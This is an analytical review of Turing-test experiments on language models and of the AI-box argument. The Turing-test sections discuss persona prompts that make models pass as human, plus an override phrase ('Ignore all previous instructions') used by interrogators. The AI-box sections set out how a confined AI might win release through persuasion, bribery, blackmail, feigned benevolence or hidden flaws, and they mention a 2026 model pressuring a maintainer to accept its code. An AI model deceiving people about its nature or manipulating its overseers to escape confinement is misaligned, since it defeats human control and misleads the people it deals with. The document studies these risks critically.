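Among the online workers, GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 111 of 147 games (75.5%). If every interrogator had tossed a coin, the model would have won 73.5 games on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of √(147 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 6.1 games. The actual total was 37.5 games above the average, or 6.2 standard deviations. Coin tosses would produce a total that high less than once in a billion experiments.

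Jones and Bergen report a distance of 5.87 standard errors from 50% because they worked with the logarithm of the odds. The odds were 111 to 36, and ln(111/36) is about 1.126. Dividing this by its standard error, √(1/111 + 1/36) ≈ 0.192, gives 5.87. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 68% to 82%, well above 50%. Each interrogator met this witness only once, so a few gullible people could not have supplied most of the wins.

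LLaMa's result among the students is harder to interpret. With the persona prompt it won 49 of 108 games, five fewer than expected by chance, a gap of less than one standard deviation. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because the win rate was not significantly below 50%. They are accepting the null hypothesis, that the true win rate is 50%, because the data did not contradict it. But the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 55%, so the data are also consistent with a true win rate of 40%, at which interrogators would spot the machine in three games out of five. An experimenter would need nearly 800 games for an 80% chance of detecting that a true win rate of 45% is below 50%.

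Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to check whether their experiment could detect a machine. Interrogators who were guessing or not paying attention would have picked ELIZA as the human half the time. ELIZA won only 11 of 60 games against students and 20 of 73 against online workers, both significantly below chance, so not everyone was guessing. But ELIZA is a crude program, and an experiment that can distinguish a 23% win rate from chance may still fail to distinguish one of 45%. The check therefore gives only limited support to LLaMa's pass among the students. GPT-4.5's result doesn't have this problem, because its win rate was well above 50%, not just indistinguishable from it.

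Rahimov and colleagues think something was wrong with the experiment because about a quarter of the verdicts favoured ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Careless interrogators may be part of the explanation. If some interrogators guessed and the rest always recognized ELIZA, its 23% win rate would mean that 46% were guessing. But guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it cannot explain how GPT-4.5 reached 73%. If 46% of the interrogators facing GPT-4.5 were also guessing, the rest must have chosen it as the human more than nine times out of ten.

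Some of the people who picked ELIZA as the human did so because it struck them as sarcastic or rude, and they did not expect an AI to behave that way.

In their criticism of the 2024 experiment, Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never outperform humans at being human, so a win rate far above 50% shows that the experimenters did something wrong. Jones and Bergen answer that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave. A model can match their idea of a person better than the real person in the other chat does. Even two real people might not split their games evenly, because one might seem more typical.

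Interrogators who choose the machine as the person 73% of the time are treating the witnesses differently. Someone who knew about this tendency could reverse each verdict and be right in 73% of games. But the interrogators did not know about it, and in most games they believed that the machine was the person.

### What interrogators asked, and what worked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, asking what the witnesses did for a living or how their day was going. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked directly whether a witness was human in 19% of games, and in 13% they tested the witness's awareness of its surroundings, such as the weather or the game's interface. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, such as the sums and chess problems Turing used as examples.

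Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as "Ignore all previous instructions." Robert French's invented cereal names would have suited this approach. But few interrogators sent such messages, and those who did may have been better at the game in other ways. To find out whether strange messages help, researchers would have to assign them to interrogators at random.

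Interrogators in the three-party games did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. But in the two-party experiment of 2024, those who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. The comparison is rough because the witnesses and format differed. Jones and Bergen suggest that questions about human experiences are easy for models because the training data contain a lot of writing about what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on one's face.

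The students asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while the online workers asked more about emotions and more often invited the witnesses to say something taboo. This difference does not seem to explain why the students did better, since they were more accurate with all but one of the strategies that Jones and Bergen classified.

To justify their verdicts, interrogators most often cited the witness's writing style, which accounted for 27% of the reasons. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Other interrogators could say only that it felt right.

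Typing mistakes are an unreliable clue. In *Human or Not?*, the designers told some bots to misspell words, so a player who believed that only humans make typing errors would easily have mistaken those bots for people. Jannai and colleagues found about 26,000 conversations in which someone commented on spelling, and players identified the bots in only 54.7% of them, compared with 60% overall.

In the three-party games, one of the best reasons for choosing a witness as the human was that the witness did not know something any AI should know. To pass as a person, a language model has to hide far more than the skill at arithmetic that worried Turing, because it has read about far more subjects than most people.

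### The persona prompt

With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa lost clearly to the human witnesses when students were the judges. Among the online workers, their win rates of 42% and 47% were not significantly below chance. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Since GPT-4.5 won clearly only with the persona prompt, a sceptic could say that the people who wrote the prompt passed the test, and the model only followed their directions.

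Jones and Bergen reject this. They argue that every AI system depends on some programming or instruction, and that ELIZA's replies also come directly from rules a person wrote. A model with no prompt would fail trivially by admitting that it was an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave like the persona by default, leaving no separate prompt to credit. Jones and Bergen accept, however, that the prompt's importance reveals a weakness. The basic prompt told the models what the test was and what they had to achieve, but the models did not work out for themselves that a shy, slangy 19-year-old would be more convincing than a helpful assistant. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen distinguishes the ability to appear humanlike, which the models have, from the ability to work out how to do so.

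The evidence is mixed on whether a weak model with a good persona prompt can do as well as a strong one. Rahimov and colleagues gave their small model similar instructions to make typing errors, use slang and never admit to being an AI, and it still lost 71% of its side-by-side games, which suggests that the model matters. In the 2024 two-party experiment, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same persona prompt and scored 50% and 54%, which was not a significant difference. The easier format may have hidden a real gap between them.

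The persona may also work by lowering the interrogator's expectations. Temtsin and colleagues compare the 2024 prompt with the character of Eugene Goostman. The prompt told the model to be young and a bit sassy, to know little and to be bad at maths, so that a poor answer would look like a teenager's indifference. Jones and Bergen reply that stylistic tricks cannot fully explain success in a three-party game, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the other chat. This is a good answer to the comparison with Goostman, but the contest was slightly uneven because nobody gave the human witnesses a character to play. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched the model if they too had posed as introverted 19-year-olds.

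Who deserves the credit makes little difference for deception, because a fraudster can write a persona prompt as easily as a researcher can. Jones told the university that it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from people.

### Longer games and contrary results

Five minutes split between two conversations leaves little time for hard questions. To test whether more time would help, Jones and Bergen ran a preregistered replication with 15-minute games that nobody could end early. They recruited 205 people on Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

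GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Interrogators were again no better than chance at telling the two language models from people. After a correction for testing several hypotheses, the evidence that GPT-5 was judged human more often than the human witnesses was only marginal, and much weaker than it was for GPT-4.5.

The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little. LLaMa is the only language model that was tested in both versions, and its win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%. If the extra ten minutes made no difference, a gap of that size would still appear by chance about one time in nine. GPT-5's lower score is harder to interpret because both the model and the time limit changed.

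Earlier three-party studies had found that people could spot the machine more than 90% of the time. In one study described by Rahimov and colleagues, interrogators played ten games of about seven minutes over WhatsApp and identified ChatGPT-4 in nine. Guessing would produce nine or more correct verdicts out of ten only about 1% of the time. But ten games are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 60% to 98%. Giunti disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 failed, partly because the data were limited.

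Temtsin and colleagues ran a more careful experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They excluded people from computer science and philosophy, let interrogators practise with the equipment first, and set no time limit. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games.

The same team also staged Turing's original game, in which a man poses as a woman, to apply Turing's scoring rule, which compares the machine's success with the man's. The men fooled the interrogator in 21 of 37 games and GPT-4-Turbo did so in one, so the model failed badly by that rule. No comparable score exists for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, because Jones and Bergen compared their models' results with chance.

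Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain why other researchers have reported passes. Their own games with the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average. But game length had no significant effect on accuracy in their data, and two models have since passed in games fixed at 15 minutes. The team replies that the machines' lead was smaller in those games and might vanish if interrogators had no time limit. This remains possible, since nobody has yet tested the stronger models without a limit.

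The choice of model and prompt more likely explains most of the gap. GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed. Its prompt told it to write formally, keep to two sentences, seldom ask a question and make frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. Jones and Bergen's GPT-4o, which also had no persona, lost 79% of its five-minute games. A detection rate of 97% for an older model with a stiff prompt and unhurried interrogators is therefore compatible with the later passes, though it shows that a fluent language model does not pass automatically.

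### Amateurs, strangers and low stakes

The interrogators in all these experiments were ordinary people with no special training. Turing wanted a jury that was not expert about machines, but this choice leaves open whether specialists would do better. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between interrogators' accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. This is weak evidence about experts, because Jones and Bergen did not recruit any. Interrogators also did not learn after each round whether they had been right, so they had little chance to improve with practice.

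Participants in Jones and Bergen's experiment also had little reason to try hard. Rahimov and colleagues point out that Jones and Bergen paid no bonus for a correct verdict and gave no quiz to check that people understood their roles. Rahimov and colleagues' own interrogators could double a payment of 50 cents by being right, and exchanged about 14 messages per conversation. But the bonus was paid in every side-by-side game and in none of the single-chat games, so the results do not show how much of the extra accuracy came from the money. Jones and Bergen propose that future experiments offer incentives, recruit experts in AI or psychology, and run for an hour or more.

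Interrogators exchanged typed messages of at most 300 characters, so they could not hear a voice, see a face or use most of the other cues by which people recognize one another. They could, however, ask whatever they liked, unlike the readers in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), who judged finished transcripts.

Finally, the interrogators were questioning strangers, and a model that can pass as a person might still fail to pass as a particular one. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system built from ten years of private messages to imitate one member of the research team. The interrogators were 20 of that person's friends and colleagues. Each chatted with two hidden players about an imaginary emergency, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The researchers set these topics to stop interrogators from asking questions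 that would have given away the answer at once, such as what they had given the person for a birthday.

In ten rounds the system competed with a friend who was imitating the same person, and interrogators chose the system in seven. In 20 rounds it competed with the person it was imitating, and interrogators chose the real person in 13. Neither result differs significantly from chance. With only 20 rounds, the 95% confidence interval for recognizing the real person runs from about 43% to 82%, so friends may be anywhere from no better than chance to much better at detecting this kind of imitation.

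## Imitation tests in other languages, media and groups, and with machine judges

In the personal imitation game, people often failed to tell a friend from an impostor, even when no machine took part. Wellyanto and colleagues first ran the game with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. One person imitated another, and the third had to pick out the real one. The interrogators succeeded in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is too close to half to rule out guessing. Human impostors fooled their friends in the other 43% of rounds, while a machine fooled one man's friends in 35% of the rounds it played against him. Turing's scoring rule compares a machine with a human impostor in this way, but with so few rounds the eight-point gap could easily be luck.

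Unlike the interrogators in most imitation tests, the man's friends did not know that a machine might be playing. When the researchers asked them afterwards, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected an AI. The system often revealed that it was a machine by overdoing the man's style, with too many emojis and three identically formatted uses of "Yo bruh". One interrogator called it incompetent and grew suspicious when it did not object. The researchers imitated only one man, using an older Google model, so the result may not hold for other people or newer systems.

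### A test in Finnish

Jones and Bergen ran their three-party experiments in English with people in the United States. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finland, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In earlier games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns. The researchers therefore preregistered the prediction that interrogators would do better than chance.

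In May 2026, 36 people completed the experiment, each acting as the interrogator in one game and the human witness in another. The interrogator typed a question, and the software showed the answers from a person and from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 side by side. Interrogators had to ask at least three questions but had no time limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. The software gave the model the length of the person's answer, so that interrogators could not use length to identify the machine.

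Seventeen of the final verdicts were correct, 16 were incorrect and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen summarize such results with the identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided) = (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 at chance and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The researchers counted 0.03 as a pass because it did not differ significantly from 0.

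With 36 games, however, the ratio is very imprecise. Changing one wrong verdict to a right one would have raised it from 0.03 to 0.08. Each verdict counts as +1, −1 or 0, and these scores had a standard deviation of 0.97. The standard error is therefore about 0.16 (0.97/√36), and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If nobody is undecided, a ratio of *r* means that interrogators are right in a share (1 + *r*)/2 of games, so the interval corresponds to being right in 35% to 68% of games. Finnish interrogators might therefore be able to spot the model two times out of three. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 360 games.

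The result does rule out near-perfect detection, which the Canterbury interrogators achieved against an older model. Colloquial Finnish misled some interrogators. They mentioned it in 23 of the 178 judgments they made after individual questions, always as a sign that the writer was human. Two of those judgments were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. One interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves, and chose an answer as the human's because it had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, over one that recommended buying Bitcoin at 18.

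Language has usually been the most reliable clue when people try to pass as members of a group they don't belong to, but it misled the Finnish interrogators because they underestimated the model. They did somewhat better when they judged by personal memories and tastes. Judging by the known limits of language models may have worked better still, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. These comparisons are rough because the two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the judgments.

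Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a persona prompt, rather than writing one themselves. The resulting prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, and avoids lists and constant friendly validation. This partly answers the objection that the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit for a pass. Bergen had distinguished appearing human from working out how to appear human. Here the model did some of the working out, though only because the researchers asked it to, and it may also have learned from published descriptions of earlier tests.

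### Spoken conversation

To pass as human, a spoken system has to sound human as well as choose the right words. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine such systems in *Human or Machine?*, including voice versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and none passed. Twenty-eight speakers recorded conversations with the systems in English or Chinese, typically 20 to 60 seconds long. In an online game, 397 people then listened to recordings and made 2,968 judgments about whether one of the speakers was human. They judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

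Overall, the listeners were right about 73% of the time. About two-thirds of the test recordings contained a machine voice, so a listener who always answered "machine" would have scored 67%. But the listeners recognized both kinds of recording at similar rates, 70% for the human ones and about 74% for the machine ones.

The researchers also had speech software read scripts written for two speakers, and added background noise. Listeners identified 64% of these recordings as machine-made, compared with 84% of the live conversations with machines. This suggests that the artificial voice only partly explains why listeners recognized the live systems. Raters scored those systems close to humans for coherence and memory, but much lower for rhythm, emphasis, hesitation and emotion. The systems also agreed, apologized and thanked people too much. For example, they might tell a speaker who mentioned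 a five-day trip around Korea that it was an absolutely amazing choice.

Some features of the experiment probably made the systems harder to detect. Listeners could not ask questions, and the researchers evened out the pauses and removed conversations in which a system revealed that it was a machine. The systems still failed, but they date from 2025, so current ones may do better. Listeners with the most experience of AI were right 79% of the time and those with the least 64%, whereas Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between experience and accuracy in text conversations.

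### Group chats

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into anonymous four-member chats that lasted three minutes and had no set topic. Afterwards every member, human or machine, had to identify the humans. The researchers report that people were 72% accurate and the agents 47%.

It is unclear whether the 72% accuracy refers to whole answers or to individual members. Di Maio and colleagues state that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else. Guessing would achieve that one time in eight, so 72% would be impressive. But they also report two figures that count individual members: only half of those named as human were human, and people found 66% of the humans. If the accuracy also counts individual members, someone who called everybody a machine would have scored 72% too. This is because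 people named as many machines as humans, so their errors offset their correct namings and their accuracy equals the share of machines among the members they judged. On this reading, people could still tell the two apart to some extent, because they named 66% of the humans and only about 25% of the machines as human.

The agents ran on four small open models and were easy to notice. Their messages were more than three times as long as the people's, which averaged 5.3 words. They also sent about 3.5 times as many messages and made half as many spelling mistakes. A better prompt or a limit on message length might remove some of these clues. Nobody tested the same agents in one-to-one chats, so the experiment does not show whether machines are easier or harder to detect in a group.

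### Single answers and live questions

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the 2026 studies, which was also the least like Turing's game. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks: captioning a picture, giving a word association, holding a conversation, naming the main colour in an image, listing three objects in an image, and moving the eyes over an image. A judge usually saw one answer, or one finished conversation, and decided whether it came from a person or a machine.

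A 2025 preprint of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, breaks the results down by task. Judges recognized 67% of human captions but 46% of machine captions, an average of 57%, where 50% is chance. The averages for the other five tasks were between 53% and 58%. A single model, GPT-4o, scored between 44% and 56% on all six tasks.

Some of these near-passes are weak evidence of how well the machine imitates people. People have no experience of reading eye movements, and when the researchers laid one picture's eye movements over another picture, judges noticed only half the time. A one-word association also gives a judge very little information.

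The researchers then ran a live version, in which the judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 through a phone app. The judges were right every time, even when the person was trying to sound like a machine. The same model had been a better imitator than most in the finished conversations, but live judges could choose revealing questions, including ones that made it reply that it was an AI program. When the test used a newer model, LLaMA-3-70B, with its safeguards switched off, 28 judges were sometimes wrong, though they did better the longer they talked. A model that passes as human in a transcript may therefore be identified when a judge can question it.

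Zhang and colleagues also recruited 33 AI experts, who were better than other judges at recognizing machine answers but no better at recognizing human ones. Telling judges after each trial whether they had been right brought only small gains, and those in the language tasks were not significant.

### Machines as judges

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. An automated judge read each pair and had to pick the conversation with the human witness. The original interrogators had been right in 54.6% of these games. The best language-model judges were more accurate than that whether or not the machine witness had a persona prompt, although their accuracy was much lower when it did.

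| Judge | All pairs | No persona prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, was the most accurate judge, at 89.4%. It relies on how predictable a text is to a language model, and the persona prompt made little difference. But its accuracy fell to 59% when the witness was ELIZA, whose rule-based replies lack the statistical traces of a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA as a machine every time. Older and smaller models were poor judges, and GPT-3.5 was right in only 40% of pairs.

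The comparison with people isn't quite fair. The interrogators had to think of questions and decide within five minutes, while the automated judges read finished transcripts of conversations that people had steered. The best automated judges were also newer than the models they judged, and their training data may have included those models' writing. Nobody yet knows how well they would recognize a current model.

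With speech, machine judges did far worse than people. Li and colleagues tested nine general-purpose models that accept audio, and the models were right 45% of the time on average. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, less than it would have scored by always answering "machine". On average the models called 62% of the human recordings human, and also about 64% of the machine ones, so as a group they could not tell the two apart. Individual models had strong biases. GPT-4o's audio version recognized 96% of the human recordings but identified only 27% of the live systems and fewer than 1% of the scripted voices as machines. SeaLLMs-Audio was biased toward answering "machine" and recognized only 11% of the human recordings.

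The AI agents in the Turing Hotel were also too ready to answer "human". In the news article *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, Agarwal (2026) reports that seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. That would fit the same pattern, but the count doesn't show how well the chatbots recognized people.

A judge who must choose between two transcripts cannot answer "human" to both, which hides this bias, but other biases can still show up. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, gave people and models a short story about an event such as a lie or a misunderstanding, followed by two written answers to a question about it. One answer came from a person and the other from GPT-4 or GPT-5. Half the time the task was to find the AI's answer, and half the time to find the person's. The 3,824 human participants made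 one choice each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged the pairs that contained their own answers.

The researchers measured success with d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of choosing the first or second position. A judge who guesses scores zero, and one who tends to pick the wrong answer scores below zero. Given the number of verdicts the researchers collected on each pair, a perfect score would be about 2.6.

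| Judge | Machine answers from | Finding the AI | Finding the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first. It also tended to choose the longer answer, whether it was asked to identify the AI or the human. Because GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did, this second bias helped it identify the AI but made it worse at identifying the human. GPT-5 had neither bias and clearly outperformed people.

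People missed clues in the answers. A simple statistical model that used 12 features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation, separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. Many people still treated length as a sign of AI, although GPT-5 no longer wrote much more than people did. Like the Finns who trusted colloquial language, they relied on an outdated idea of how machines write. Those who often used chatbots had adjusted better, at least when they were looking for the AI.

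GPT-5's explanations were less reliable than its verdicts. It often named features that predicted its choices but got their direction wrong. For example, it cited detail and readability as signs of AI, although it was more likely to judge an answer human if it had these features. People's explanations matched their choices better. The experiment used single answers to fixed questions, from models without instructions to sound human, so GPT-5 might judge less accurately if the models were given a persona or in a live conversation.

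Training can make a machine judge much more accurate. Li and colleagues trained an audio model to rate recordings on 18 features, including rhythm, breathing sounds and flattery, and then combine the ratings into a verdict. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 96%. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers that beat people on most of their six tasks. But part of that advantage came from practice. When the caption classifiers learned from only as many examples as people had seen with feedback, people did better.

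### Whether machines could replace human judges

A machine judge can show whether a conversation contains clues to its source, but not whether a person would notice them, which is what a test of deception measures. In Zhang and colleagues' conversation task, an older chatbot called Blenderbot was the hardest model for people to recognize and the easiest for their classifier. An experimenter who used the classifier instead of people would have ranked Blenderbot as the least deceptive model, when it was the one that fooled people most.

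In 1996 Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, which a machine passes if it judges as well as people do. GPTZero and the best language models judge better than people. But a stand-in for human judges would need to make the same mistakes as people, and none of these studies has found a machine that does. Persona prompts mislead both language models and people, so a model might help researchers choose promising prompts before they recruit human interrogators. A website that wants to keep bots out can use the most accurate detector, whether or not it shares human weaknesses.

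### What makes the most difference

Results vary most with the judge. On the same 557 pairs of transcripts, accuracy ranged from 40% with GPT-3.5 as the judge to 89% with GPTZero. It also matters whether judges can ask questions. People who could barely recognize machines in finished conversations identified GPT-3.5 every time when they could question it.

When the judges are ordinary people, the prompt has the clearest effect. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate with no other change to the model. The medium may matter as much, because no spoken system did nearly as well as the best text models. But the speech experiment also used different systems, prompts and formats, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the voice.

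The evidence on shared background is weaker. Finnish interrogators did no better than chance, and the man's friends did not reliably recognize him. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another experiment in which machine imitations of a particular person failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Knowing someone well probably helps, but there were too few games with Finns and with friends to detect anything except a very large advantage.

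## The argument that a confined AI could talk its way out, and the games played to test it

A gatekeeper in the AI-box story only has to keep refusing the machine's request, not detect a machine. Many people have been sure they could do this against any opponent. The argument that they are wrong concerns machines much more intelligent than any person. Nobody has such a machine to test it on, so the only direct evidence comes from role-played games.

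### The claim and what it rests on

Yudkowsky presented the dispute in 2002 as a short dialogue. The first speaker proposes keeping an AI on sealed hardware until its programmers are convinced it is safe. The second answers that a transhuman AI, one that thinks faster and better than a human, would talk them into releasing it, because "Humans are not secure." The first insists that he can always say no. Yudkowsky sided with the second speaker and argued that a transhuman "can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He described others who denied this just as strongly and could not imagine how even a transhuman AI could persuade them once they had made up their minds.

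Confinement can fail even if the AI cannot control the gatekeeper's mind. The gatekeeper might open the box because a forged safety report looks sound, or because they want a cure the AI has promised.

The more modest version assumes that the system wants to get out, and adds three premises. The first is that someone has to read what the system writes, or there was no point in building it. The second is that persuasive power grows with intelligence and does not level off near the best human persuaders. The third is that for every gatekeeper, however determined, there is some message that would change their mind.

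The premise about resolve gives the argument little support on its own. Every combination lock opens to some sequence of numbers, but most thieves still can't open it. Similarly, even if some message would persuade the gatekeeper, the system has to find it through a narrow channel before the gatekeeper ends the conversation. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that greater intelligence makes this search succeed.

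### From Vinge to Bostrom

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had made a similar argument nine years earlier in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He was answering Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, the prisoner would have a year to think in about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and about 228 years during a two-hour conversation.

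Vinge's prisoner has an ordinary mind that runs very fast, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". But more time to think does not bring more information. The prisoner can study three sentences from a guard for a century and still know little about the guard.

The philosopher David Chalmers hoped to prevent manipulation by keeping the system ignorant of people. *The leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk in which he proposed going slowly and creating AI inside a simulated world, with no input from outside and no way out. People could watch the simulated minds, but those minds could not see how anyone reacted, so they would have no feedback to learn manipulation from.

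By 2010 Chalmers had concluded that a truly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. Observing the system at all lets information out, and the people who receive that information can also open the box. A system that could talk to them might describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save within days. If it had access to human texts, it could work out much of human psychology without any conversation. Even the design of the simulated world might hold clues about its designers.

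Chalmers distinguished AI+, which is more intelligent than people, from AI++, which is far more intelligent. He thought an AI++ that could communicate with people would get out if it wanted to. He still recommended confining AI to virtual worlds, because they would probably hold the earlier systems for a time, and people could study those systems before deciding what to do next.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed an "Oracle", a confined AI that only answers questions. An Oracle might get out by feigning benevolence, by bribery or blackmail, or, without asking to be released, by giving answers whose effects on the world eventually lead someone to release it. Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, adds that people might become dependent on the machine. He still considers Oracles strictly safer than AIs that can act freely, and suggests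 many further precautions.

Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, he treats boxing as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do, and observes that an AI must interact with the world to be useful. In a summary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher explains that an AI might send radio signals by moving electrons around in its processors, and that a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, might stop it. Such a cage would not block the answers the gatekeeper reads on a screen. *Superintelligence 8*, the guide to an earlier chapter, lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI seeking control. Bostrom recommended boxing only as a supplement to giving the system acceptable goals.

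These writers largely agree that a box is worth having for early systems but would not contain a superintelligence. They had no measurements and reasoned from what a mind far beyond the human level ought to be able to do, so their agreement is not independent evidence that such a mind could escape.

### Refusals, committees and tricks

A commenter on *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a 2013 report by Tuxedage, a frequent player of the game, suggested trying to persuade a hostile two-year-old to eat vegetables. The adult is far more intelligent but may well fail, because the child isn't weighing reasons. Perhaps a stubborn gatekeeper could resist a more intelligent AI in the same way.

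But the builders employ a gatekeeper because they would like to release the machine if it proves safe. Unlike a toddler, such a gatekeeper has to listen to evidence and be willing to act on it. The builders could instead decide never to release the machine and use only its answers. Talking anyone out of that policy would be much harder, though Yudkowsky's strong claim is that a superintelligence would succeed even then. The policy also gives up most of what the machine could do, and it doesn't remove the danger in the answers themselves.

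Another defence is to require several gatekeepers. Suppose that each of five has a 10% chance of giving in, and that their decisions are independent. If all five must agree, the chance of release is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If any one of them can open the box alone, the chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, which is worse than with a single gatekeeper. In practice, their decisions are unlikely to be independent. The same argument may work on all five, and the first gatekeeper to change their mind can start persuading the others. If the five always decided alike, the chance would be 10% under either rule, the same as with one gatekeeper.

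Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, thought that people could always pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. This would work if people wanted to stop the machine, but not if it had already persuaded those with access to the switch to leave it on.

A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* expects a real AI to rely much more on trickery than on persuasion, and hopes that researchers don't study persuasion merely because it is more stimulating. An AI might hide a flaw in a design its operators requested, though others in the discussion disagreed about how easily engineers would find such a flaw. If the commenter is right, a box is less safe than it would seem from the persuasion argument alone, and operators need to inspect the AI's work better as well as resist persuasion more firmly. An AI can also combine trickery and persuasion,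 as when a model in 2026 pressured a real software maintainer to accept its code.

Developers have mostly not confined their models. Datawitch observes in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024) that OpenAI and Google gave their models internet access within months of launching them. One commenter thinks this was predictable, since companies have to pay for their research somehow. Another replies that a company's safety reviewers now do the gatekeeper's job, because they read what a model writes and decide, under a deadline, whether to approve its release. This commenter thinks the reviewers are too confident that nothing the model writes could mislead them.

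### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

The dispute over how much persuasion can achieve revived in 2026, when researchers had results from real models. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that AI could soon become much more persuasive than the best humans, and that many of the most likely early routes to an AI takeover depend on this ability. He describes three levels of human persuader: the median person, the median professional at their own trade, and the very best, such as Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. A superhuman persuader would be clearly better than the very best in several important ways, but it would not need hypnosis or a message that hijacks a brain as malicious code hijacks a program.

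*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that even a small advantage over people in persuasion could be enough, which is a lower standard than taking over a mind through a terminal. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes the danger as coming from a useful adviser. People would have every reason to trust such an adviser, so its occasional wrong advice would be hard to notice. A gatekeeper who had benefited from an AI's answers for a year might let it out without a dramatic plea.

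A critic commenting on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* asks what catastrophic belief an AI would spread that human advisers would not have spread anyway. The critic also expects developers to restrict what models can say on the most important questions, including whether the models are safe. If those restrictions held, a confined AI would lose some of its most useful arguments.

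Current models are already persuasive in short conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI models beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, though coached experts could tie a model limited to human speed and message length. Much of the models' advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. This matters for a confined AI because the gatekeeper controls the channel and could limit how much the AI says.

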